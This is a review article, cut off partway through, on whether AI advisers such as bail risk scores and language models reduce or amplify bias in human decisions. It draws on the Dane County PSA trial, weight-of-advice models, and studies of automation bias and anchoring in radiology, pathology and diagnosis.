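# Do AI Advisers Reduce or Amplify Bias in Institutional Decisions? Evidence from Experiments and Field Deployments

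## AI advice in institutions and how its effect is measured

Courts, clinics, employers and public agencies often give the person deciding a case a computer's estimate, which that person is free to ignore. The estimate may be a risk score, a predicted diagnosis or a paragraph from a language model. The term "AI adviser" here covers any score or model whose output a person sees before making the final decision. Researchers have found examples of such advice correcting people's errors, passing on errors of its own, and changing very little.

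WisContext's *Data-Driven Tools Increasingly Aid Judges In Pretrial Jail Decisions* (2019) describes a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, on 25 May 2018. The court commissioner, the official who rules at these hearings, had the results of a statistical tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The defendant, a 27-year-old man, had spent 11 days in jail. He had three pending misdemeanour cases, one over a physical fight with his fiancée, and had already missed a court date. An intern for the district attorney asked for $300 cash bail. The PSA rated the defendant's risk of a new crime at 3 out of 6 and his risk of failing to appear at 4 out of 6, with no flag for violence. The accompanying recommendation was a "signature bond", meaning release on a signed promise to return. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the assessment.

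The defendant and his file are the case, the commissioner is the decision-maker, the scores and recommendation are the advice, and the signature bond is the final decision. The outcome is what the defendant did next. He came to court two months later with no new offences, then in October missed a morning hearing that he thought was in the afternoon, and turned up later the same day. Nobody knows what the commissioner would have ordered without the tool, and a close call might have ended in the same decision, so this outcome can't be counted as a success for the tool.

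The PSA is a statistical risk score, the older sort of adviser. It rests on an analysis of about 750,000 past cases from some 300 jurisdictions and uses nine factors, most of them about criminal history. Age is the only demographic factor; the formula uses neither race nor gender. That does not keep past human judgement out of it, since a prior conviction records what police, prosecutors and judges once decided as well as what the defendant did. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, is hopeful about such tools but points to two ways in which discrimination can enter them: through the inputs, and through the thing the model has to predict. (A new arrest, for instance, depends partly on where the police patrol.)

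Language models are newer advisers. They are trained on a great deal of human writing, and developers usually then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. Human judgements therefore influence the model at both stages, and nobody can list the factors behind a given answer as they can with the PSA's nine. A language model can also give bail advice without being trained specifically on bail data. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, gave Llama 3, an open model from Meta, the PSA's inputs for each defendant and asked it to choose between cash bail and release.

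### Bias, noise and gaps between groups

Bias is error in a consistent direction. Noise is unwanted scatter between judgements of similar cases, as when two commissioners would treat the same defendant differently. In an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the arithmetic that joins them:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

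For numerical estimates, accuracy means a low mean squared error, which is the square of the average error (bias) plus the variance. Advice can lower this total while raising one of the terms. Suppose officials overestimate defendants' risk by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Their mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. Now suppose they all receive a score that pulls their estimates together, cutting the standard deviation to 2, but the score is too high and raises their average overestimate to 4. Their mean squared error falls to 16 + 4 = 20, so their estimates are more accurate overall but also more biased.

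A group disparity is a difference between groups in average estimates, decisions or error rates. It is bias against a group when it persists among people who are alike in what the decision is about. Disparity can grow even when accuracy improves and nobody faces a larger error than before. Suppose officials overestimate everyone's risk by 3 points. If advice corrects the mistake for only one group, overall accuracy improves, but the groups' average errors, which were equal, now differ by 3 points.

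Something somewhat similar may have happened in Dane County, where the 2018 hearing was part of a randomized trial. Using early data from that trial, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, found that the PSA had little effect on decisions overall. They also found what they call only suggestive evidence that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. An existing gap between the sexes grew, though gender is not an input to the PSA, and racial differences hardly changed.

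### Why institutions adopted statistical advice

The case for these tools is older than machine learning. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared a statistical formula with the informal judgement of trained clinicians, and the formula did as well or better in every one. Twenty-five years later Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, could find no study in which clinicians beat a formula that used the same information. In one of Dawes's examples, a graduate admissions committee at the University of Oregon gave applicants ratings that correlated 0.19 with the ratings faculty later gave the students. Predictions from a regression on test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated 0.38 with the faculty ratings, and a score that weighted those three items equally correlated 0.48.

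Dawes also described a method psychologists call bootstrapping, in which a researcher fits a formula to an expert's past judgements and then uses the formula in place of the expert. In one study of psychiatric diagnosis, the formula outperformed the clinical psychologist it imitated in 26 of 29 cases. The formula used no information that the psychologist lacked. According to the explanation Dawes reports, it did better because it applied the psychologist's underlying policy consistently. A formula fitted to a prejudiced expert would apply the prejudice just as consistently, so bootstrapping removes noise from the expert's judgements but not bias.

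Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein revived the argument in *Noise* (2021). They recommend a "noise audit", in which an organization gives the same realistic case to many interchangeable employees and measures how far their answers differ. Before an audit at an insurance company, executives expected underwriters' answers to differ by about 10 percent, but the answers differed by about 55 percent. Kahneman told Nesterak that an organization that finds such variability in simple judgements might replace the human judgement with a rule or an algorithm.

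The old comparisons gave institutions a good reason to want statistical help, but they tested a formula alone against a person alone, usually on identical information. Courts and hospitals went on to install formulas that advise a person. A Dane County commissioner, for example, also reads a police affidavit, may hear about the defendant's job and family, and makes the final decision. Formulas also do not outperform people everywhere. In medicine, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) found that diagnostic rules were rarely better than clinicians and generally traded missed diagnoses against false alarms. According to the review, rules tested by themselves may also perform differently once clinicians use them as support.

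### Three arrangements to compare

A full evaluation needs unassisted decisions (the person without the AI), assisted decisions (the person with it) and AI-alone decisions (the output applied directly). Advice reduces bias when assisted decisions are less biased than unassisted ones, and amplifies it when they are more biased. Testing the model by itself measures bias only in AI-alone decisions, because the person may disregard an accurate score, follow it in the wrong cases, or have a bias opposite to that of the score.

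The Dane County trial is the best court example of the comparison. Clerks calculated the PSA for every case but gave the commissioner the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, around 40% of the trial's cases. Decisions matched the PSA's recommendation about 70% of the time when the commissioner had not seen it, and about 75.5% of the time with the printout. On net, the advice changed roughly one decision in eighteen. When the PSA and the commissioner differed, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher. By Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, it recommended cash bail in 195 of the 284 cases where the two differed and the commissioner had no printout.

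Establishing whether those moves were improvements is harder. A commissioner can err by demanding cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble (a false positive) or by releasing someone who goes on to offend (a false negative). Individual false positives can't be identified, because nobody sees how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. This is known as the selective labels problem. Randomization partly solves it, because odd- and even-numbered cases contain, on average, the same share of defendants who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Each of these defendants receives either a signature bond or unnecessary bail, so if the printout raises the share who rightly get a signature bond by two percentage points, it must lower the share who get unnecessary bail by the same amount.

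Ben-Michael and colleagues used this method and found no significant change in the commissioner's error rate when the PSA was available. No one in the trial was subject to a decision by the PSA alone, so they could only calculate upper and lower limits for its errors, but these were tight enough to show that the PSA alone would have produced more unnecessary bail than the commissioner did. Llama 3 would also have produced more. If an unnecessary bail order counts at least 1.78 times as heavily as a release followed by a new crime, the data favour the commissioner over the PSA. At lower ratios the comparison is ambiguous, and the data did not favour the PSA at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

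The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covers both bail decisions and their outcomes. (The DMF is the framework that turns PSA scores into a recommendation.) Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the commissioner had the printout and 58% when the commissioner did not. Across the whole trial, however, the two groups had almost identical rates of new crime, at 28% and 27%, and the researchers found no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. They guess that this was because the PSA separated high from low risk poorly in this county and because bail hardly deterred anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would have behaved differently because of bail. If the second guess is right, even perfect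 advice could have prevented little crime in this county.

### How far people move towards advice

Laboratory researchers measure the pull of advice more directly. A participant gives a first estimate, sees the advice, and gives a final estimate. The weight of advice, *w*, is the share of the distance that the participant covers:

$$w = \frac{\text{final} - \text{own}}{\text{advice} - \text{own}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{final} = \text{own} + w\,(\text{advice} - \text{own})$$

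The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who first puts a risk at 60, reads a score of 40 and settles on 50 has a weight of 0.5. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, and its definition of advice covers algorithms as well as people. The average weight was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) applies the same measure to advice from a language model. Participants worked out the monthly payment needed to reach a financial goal, then saw the average of 20 answers from GPT.

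*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the ratio is unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. A person who changes an estimate from 40 to 43 after advice of 41 has a weight of 3, which probably reflects second thoughts more than trust in the adviser. Researchers often truncate such values to the range from 0 to 1.

The formula has a consequence for bias that is easy to derive. Suppose *w* is the same for every case. Average the final estimates within each of two groups, subtract one average from the other, and the result is

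$$\text{final gap} = (1-w)\times\text{person's gap} + w\times\text{adviser's gap}$$

Suppose a person rates one of two equally risky groups 10 points riskier than the other, and the adviser rates it 4 points riskier. If the person gives the advice a weight of *w* = 0.5, the final gap is 5 + 2 = 7 points. At the weight of 0.32 that people give to advisers that seem poor, it would be about 8.1. If instead the person's gap is 4 and the adviser's is 10, a weight of 0.5 amplifies the person's bias from 4 points to 7. With a constant weight, whether advice reduces or amplifies the person's bias depends only on whose gap is larger.

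If the weight *w* is constant and between 0 and 1, the gap in final estimates lies between the two gaps it combines. It can be larger than both only if the weight varies by case or group, for example when people follow advice more readily if it fits a stereotype.

In practice, people do not give advice a constant weight. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues examined over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. They found that compromise was the most common response overall, but that in some studies people more often ignored the advice entirely. This variation does not by itself invalidate the result. If half the officials ignore the adviser and half copy it, the average gap is still 7, provided that the choice to ignore it is unrelated to the case.

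In yes-or-no decisions, the gap between groups can widen even when an official weighs advice the same way for everyone. For example, an official might set bail whenever estimated risk exceeds 50, with estimates that average 51 for one group and 49 for the other and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The official would then set bail for about 54% of the first group and 46% of the second, a gap of 8 points. An adviser with the same averages and equally large but unrelated errors would produce the same gap alone. If the official averages the two estimates, the standard deviation falls to about 7 and the gap in bail rates grows to 11 points, although the official gives the advice the same weight in every case and the gap in average estimates is still 2. A widened gap in decisions is therefore weaker evidence of selective advice-taking than a widened gap in estimates.

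### What each kind of study can show

Vignette experiments give participants written cases, often hypothetical. The researcher controls the advice, can change a defendant's race and nothing else, and can collect an estimate both before and after the advice, as the weight formula requires. These experiments are less realistic than court decisions because participants' decisions send nobody to jail, many participants have never decided such cases professionally, and no lawyer is arguing with them.

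Randomized field trials like Dane County's measure the effect of AI advice on real decisions and later outcomes. They seldom yield a weight of advice, since a commissioner does not write down a first estimate before reading the printout. They can also underestimate the effect, because an official who reads scores in half of all hearings may start to think in the same terms during the other half. Ben-Michael and colleagues have to assume that this did not happen, and they restrict their analysis to first arrests to make the assumption more plausible. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data and simulated judges to examine how an experiment's design changes the effect it measures.

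Natural experiments use variation that researchers did not create. Ben-Michael and colleagues list several sources: agencies that introduce a tool at different dates, cut-off scores at which the recommendation flips, and courts that assign cases more or less at random to strict and lenient judges. Such studies can cover many real decisions, but they depend on the assumption that nothing else differed between the cases being compared. That assumption can easily fail in a simple before-and-after comparison, as it does in New Jersey. The state adopted the PSA in January 2017, and its pretrial jail population fell by 43.9% between December 2015 and December 2018. But New Jersey also eliminated almost all cash bail, and the policy analyst Logan Koepke told WisContext that pretrial jailing had been falling before the state adopted the tool.

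## Automation bias: accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is accepting automated advice despite available evidence that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Decision-makers who give all advice the same weight are swayed as much by wrong advice as by right advice. To do better, they have to notice which advice is wrong, and they often have the information to do so. For example, a bail commissioner can read the police affidavit, and a radiologist can look at the scan.

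Accepting wrong advice is an error of commission, as when a radiologist records a healthy scan as suspicious because the software rated it suspicious. Missing a problem that the software did not flag, such as a visible tumour, is an error of omission. Institutions probably find errors of omission harder to spot, because the file contains no wrong recommendation to question.

A wrong decision that agrees with wrong advice isn't always automation bias, since the person might have made the same mistake alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with 20 radiology residents, counts every answer that matches the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias, so it may overstate the effect.

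Complacency is a related failure to monitor automation. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A busy nurse who stops checking an automatic drip pump is complacent even if the pump never fails. Automation bias affects decisions, and it can occur even when someone has looked at the evidence before deferring to the machine. The two concepts overlap in errors of omission, because not looking is often why people miss a problem the machine didn't flag.

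Relying on an adviser that is usually right is not in itself a bias either. Someone who does so will occasionally accept wrong advice, but if the error would have taken hours to find, accepting the advice may still have been the right policy.

### Origins in aviation

The term comes from research on cockpits in the 1990s, when computers were taking over tasks such as planning fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly scenarios that gave them chances to make both kinds of error. They describe automation bias as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching vigilantly for information. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka gave students a simplified version of the same work. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. An automated aid announced events and recommended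 responses, but it sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. The students knew this, and knew that the map and gauges were always right.

### Radiologists and a simulated adviser

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known medical experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The table gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

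| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the more experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those mammograms right. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which produces false alarms.

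These figures show how strongly the suggestions influenced the radiologists, but not how much harm they did, because the study had no unassisted readings for comparison. The inexperienced group's accuracy across all 40 mammograms works out at about 62%. The advice helped this group overall if they would have scored 55% alone, even though 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, but it did a lot of damage if they would have scored 75%.

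Simulating the adviser let the researchers choose which suggestions were wrong and include enough errors to measure. A system that was wrong 5% of the time would have made about two errors in 40 mammograms, too few to compare groups of radiologists. But because the researchers set the error rate, the experiment is a poor guide to how often advice misleads radiologists at work. Sánchez (2026) makes this point in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in diagnosis, and adds that the readings had no consequences for patients. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and the inexperienced radiologists responded to each suggestion as they did in the experiment, their overall accuracy would be about 77%.

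Radiologists might accept a wrong suggestion more readily when errors are rare than they did in this experiment, where errors were common, because people who often see an adviser fail may grow suspicious of it. A real system's mistakes may also be easier or harder to recognise than planted ones. Sánchez also reports a large randomized trial in Swedish breast screening, in which a real system raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, so a system can be beneficial overall even if radiologists are susceptible to its wrong suggestions.

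One small study of omission errors does include unassisted readings. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 breast examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, which looks a lot like complacency. The researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so the 32-point drop is again not an estimate of the effect in ordinary screening.

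Experience may protect people better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of cases as unremarkable without the AI and only 23.3% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63.3% both with and without the AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune, but it suggests that the large effect on experts in the mammography experiment won't occur in every task.

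Automation bias may also not be specific to automation. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers measure as automation bias is therefore probably ordinary deference to advice, and a hospital might see the same mistakes if its physicians consulted a confident colleague instead of an AI.

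### Trained physicians and a language model

Unlike a BI-RADS suggestion, which is a single number, a language model's advice can include a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors who had been taught about such models would catch their errors. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary medical resources. Half the doctors were offered the original recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six.

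The trial's registration, in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. This matters because a mistake that no participant could have detected would test medical knowledge instead of automation bias.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had seen. They assessed the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and in 76.1% with the flawed set.

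The 14-point difference averages over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the flawed recommendations did no harm in the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points. The loss among physicians who actually read the wrong advice may have been larger still, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. (The estimate would be too high if physicians who noticed an error then distrusted good advice in the remaining cases.)

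The trial shows that these physicians could still be swayed by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. It also can't show whether physicians with the flawed set did worse than they would have done with no AI. Physicians may not rely on a model as heavily with real patients. In the live trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers found no sign that doctors were copying AI-generated content into their notes.

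Skitka compared kinds of training in an experiment with 144 students. The automated aid gave each student or pair of students six wrong instructions. Those who had learned about errors of omission and commission followed 2.59 of them on average, against 3.84 after the standard training, but they missed just as many events that the aid did not announce. Performance did not improve significantly when students were told that they must verify the aid's instructions, when a second crew member watched the same screen, or when the word "Verify" appeared with each instruction.

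In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) changed what physicians see next to the advice rather than giving them more training. Their 72 physicians, again with AI training, assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. This time both groups received flawed advice, and one group also received a two-part nudge. The first part told physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, to set their general expectations. The second gave each recommendation an accuracy rating, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour, to help them focus on the doubtful ones. Each rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families.

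Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the confidence interval is wide (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). They received both parts of the nudge together, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped. My guess is that it was the case-specific rating.

The traffic-light rating also adds second opinions from other models, so it is more than a reminder to be careful. Those models may detect planted errors more easily than natural ones. ChatGPT's own mistakes may come from gaps that the other models share, in which case the rating could be green beside a wrong diagnosis.

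### Effort and attitude

Physicians in these trials could reject a recommendation with little effort, but in many jobs, disagreeing with the system creates extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 2,784 online workers who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, and marked each as correct or incorrect. The researchers scored the last seven, of which four were wrong. A random half of the workers also had to find and enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

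Workers with this extra task made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong figures, as one would expect from automation bias, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for workers who only had to mark the error, and the difference disappeared in Beck and colleagues' regression analysis. The extra task didn't make workers less accurate overall, but it is still a concern for institutions that care most about missed errors.

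A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference, and neither did making the first three figures all right or all wrong. The type of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82% of altered digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. More vigilance would probably not have helped them spot many more of these.

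Beck and colleagues had also surveyed 1,230 of the workers about their attitudes to AI at least a week earlier. Workers with more negative attitudes caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so something else about the sceptics may explain the result. The mix of cases also favoured them, because four of the seven figures were wrong. A worker who rejected every figure would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for one who accepted every figure.

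The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, so a more reliable AI could reverse their advantage. Suppose a sceptic rejects 75% of wrong figures and 25% of correct ones, while an enthusiast rejects 60% and 15%. If four in seven figures are wrong, the sceptic judges 75% of all figures correctly and the enthusiast 71%. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptic still judges 75% correctly, but the enthusiast judges 84% correctly.

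### When following the advice is a bias

Suppose, then, that an adviser is right 95% of the time and checking its advice is costly. Let *q* be the share of advice that is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches wrong advice, and *f* the chance that a check leads the person to reject right advice. If a wrong decision costs *L* in either direction and a check costs *c*, checking is worthwhile when

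$$\bigl[q\,d-(1-q)\,f\bigr]\,L > c$$

If each check uses £10 of a benefits officer's time, perfect checks pay for themselves when a wrong decision costs more than £200. If the officer catches only 31% of errors, as the workers facing the emissions-reporting rules did, the threshold rises to about £645, even if the officer never rejects correct advice. Following the adviser unchecked is sensible when a wrong decision would cost less than the threshold, though it will produce some errors that look like automation bias afterwards.

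Checking advice can increase errors even when it takes no extra time or effort. In 1,000 cases where the advice is wrong 50 times, a reviewer who catches 80% of wrong advice and rejects only 5% of right advice would correct 40 errors but introduce about 48. The total would rise from 50 to about 58. Such a reviewer should usually defer to the advice, unless missed errors do much more harm than needless corrections.

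But 95% is an average, and the adviser may be less accurate in some kinds of case. It may be right only 60% of the time when a document in the file contradicts it, for example. In those cases *q* would be 0.4, and a perfect £10 check would be worthwhile whenever a mistake costs more than £25. Ignoring the contradiction because the adviser is usually right would then be a bias, even though the officer could reasonably accept the advice unchecked in most other cases. Similarly, an inexperienced radiologist who has just seen ten correct suggestions has some reason to defer on an ambiguous image, but less reason when the image plainly contradicts the suggestion.

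Skitka's first experiment is close to a clean test of automation bias, because the students could check the aid by glancing at instruments they knew to be accurate. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 83 of the 88, compared with 72 for students without it. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid, and followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

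Overall, the students with the aid did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. They still showed automation bias, because they could have used the aid's announcements as prompts and checked the gauges before acting. They don't seem to have skipped the checks to save effort, since they found the work no easier than the students without the aid did and were no better at tracking the target. They also underrated the aid, estimating on average that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

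## Anchoring: how an early machine estimate shifts judgement

A person can reject advice and still be influenced by it. Suppose a pathologist would have put the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample at 20%. The software shows 60%, which she thinks is far too high, and she settles on 35%. The software has raised her estimate by 15 points, but this is not automation bias in the usual sense because she hasn't accepted its advice.

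Anchoring is the tendency of a number or answer seen early to pull later judgements towards it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the idea in 1974, using numbers irrelevant to the question. People started from the number and adjusted too little. Any movement towards an irrelevant number is a mistake, but AI advice usually contains some information, so a sensible person should move part of the way towards it.

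### How far a person should move

If neither the person nor the AI is biased, and their errors are unrelated, the weight of advice that minimises mean squared error is

$$w^{*}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{person}}^{2}}{\sigma_{\text{person}}^{2}+\sigma_{\text{AI}}^{2}}$$

where each σ is the standard deviation of that party's errors. The best weight is 0.5 for an AI that is as accurate as the person and 0.2 for one whose errors are twice as large. The pathologist who moved from 20% to 35% gave the advice a weight of 0.375, which is too little in the first case and too much in the second. A weight of advice is therefore not evidence of anchoring bias unless we also know how good the advice was.

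Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, draw the same distinction for yes-or-no decisions. Simplified, their model is

$$\text{final odds}=(\text{odds from the file})^{\alpha}\times(\text{odds from the AI})^{\beta}\times(\text{prior odds})^{\gamma}$$

A rational person has all three exponents equal to 1, and a person who anchors on the AI has a β above 1. Suppose a student is equally likely to pass or fail before anyone looks at the file, and the file favours a pass by 6 to 1. An AI that is right four times in five predicts a fail, which is evidence of 4 to 1 for a fail. A rational teacher still predicts a pass, at odds of 6 to 4. A teacher with a β of 2 treats the AI's evidence as 16 to 1 and predicts a fail.

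Some experiments compare people's judgements before and after they receive advice, as studies of the weight of advice do. In a yes-or-no task, advice may make a person less sure of an answer without changing it, so *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) also has participants rate their confidence both times.

Other experiments randomize whether people see the AI's answer before or after forming their own. Both groups end up with the same information, so perfectly rational people would reach the same conclusions in either order. If the groups' conclusions differ, order matters, but the difference doesn't show which group is closer to what a perfectly rational person would conclude, because people who answer first may anchor on their own answer.

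### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts, of whom 25 were pathologists and 15 had more than 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. At least two weeks later, they assessed the same images again with an AI's prediction on the screen. The AI was a working model that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

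The AI made the experts more accurate on average. Their mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. In a regression predicting the final estimates, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44.

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the 0.44 weight as moderate anchoring, but a sensible expert would give roughly the same weight to an equally accurate AI. Splitting the cases by the quality of the advice gives better evidence of anchoring. Experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and still gave it 0.30 when it was further away. They evidently had some ability to recognise worse advice, but they didn't disregard it.

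These weights are hard to interpret because no group in the experiment repeated the task without AI. An expert who looks at the same image weeks later will often give a different estimate. If the first estimate was badly wrong, the second will probably be closer to the truth, and so closer to a good AI prediction, even if the expert ignores the AI. The 0.44, and especially the 0.74, are therefore probably too high as measures of the AI's influence.

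Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias separately, using the 25% tumour-cell threshold that a sample must reach for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had first been on the correct side of the threshold followed a wrong AI prediction across it. In 29 others, a correct prediction led the expert to fix a mistake. So although the AI brought the average estimate closer to the truth, experts who followed it across the threshold were wrong more often than right. Some estimates near 25% would have crossed on a second look without AI. The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, so the risk when the AI was wrong must have been higher.

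There were 19 of these threshold errors with the countdown and 19 without, but time pressure seemed to make them worse. The average deviation from the truth in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. The weight on the AI's prediction also rose under time pressure, from 0.41 to 0.48.

That rise may not be a bias. The countdown increased the experts' unaided errors by about 13%, so they had good reason to rely more on the AI. If the AI was as accurate as an unhurried expert and its errors were unrelated to the expert's, the best weight to give its estimate would rise from 0.50 to 0.56, about the same increase that Rosbach and colleagues observed.

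More experienced experts relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the prediction) to 1 (adopting it), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, although only two participants were in the lowest band. Experts who had been more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point scale. But reliance was 0.08 higher for each point of confidence in the assisted estimate. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured makes people follow the AI, but experts who have moved to the AI's figure may instead feel surer because the two now agree.

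### Early attempts to weaken the anchor

If people anchor because adjusting takes effort, more time should reduce anchoring. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 47 online workers who predicted whether students would pass a class. The workers had the student's details, an AI's prediction and between 10 and 25 seconds for each case. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. Workers disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25.

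The workers had some reason to trust the AI. The researchers had told them it was 85% accurate, but only 58% of its predictions in the test were right.

In a second experiment, with 479 workers, Rastogi and colleagues tried giving people more time only when the AI had low confidence. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every assisted group, about the same as for workers with no AI. The benefit appeared only when the AI was wrong and had low confidence. In those cases, workers who got extra time and could see the AI's low confidence were right 44% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% in the other assisted groups. Workers without AI were right in about 62% of the same cases, so extra time and visible confidence together restored only a small part of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

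Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before they saw the advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The researchers tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, in which participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion (a commit-first design), wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The three designs did not differ significantly, and the main results pool them.

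| Share who chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Cases where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing helped participants a lot when the AI was wrong but hardly changed their overall accuracy, so they must have been less accurate when the AI was right. The averages in the table imply that they were correct in about 67% of those cases with forcing and 72% without it. Participants also tended to prefer and trust the designs in which they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes.

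These online workers had little expertise and little at stake. Later experiments have tested how the order of advice affects professionals, with mixed results.

### Professionals who see the AI first or second

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment of this kind. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's assessments from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

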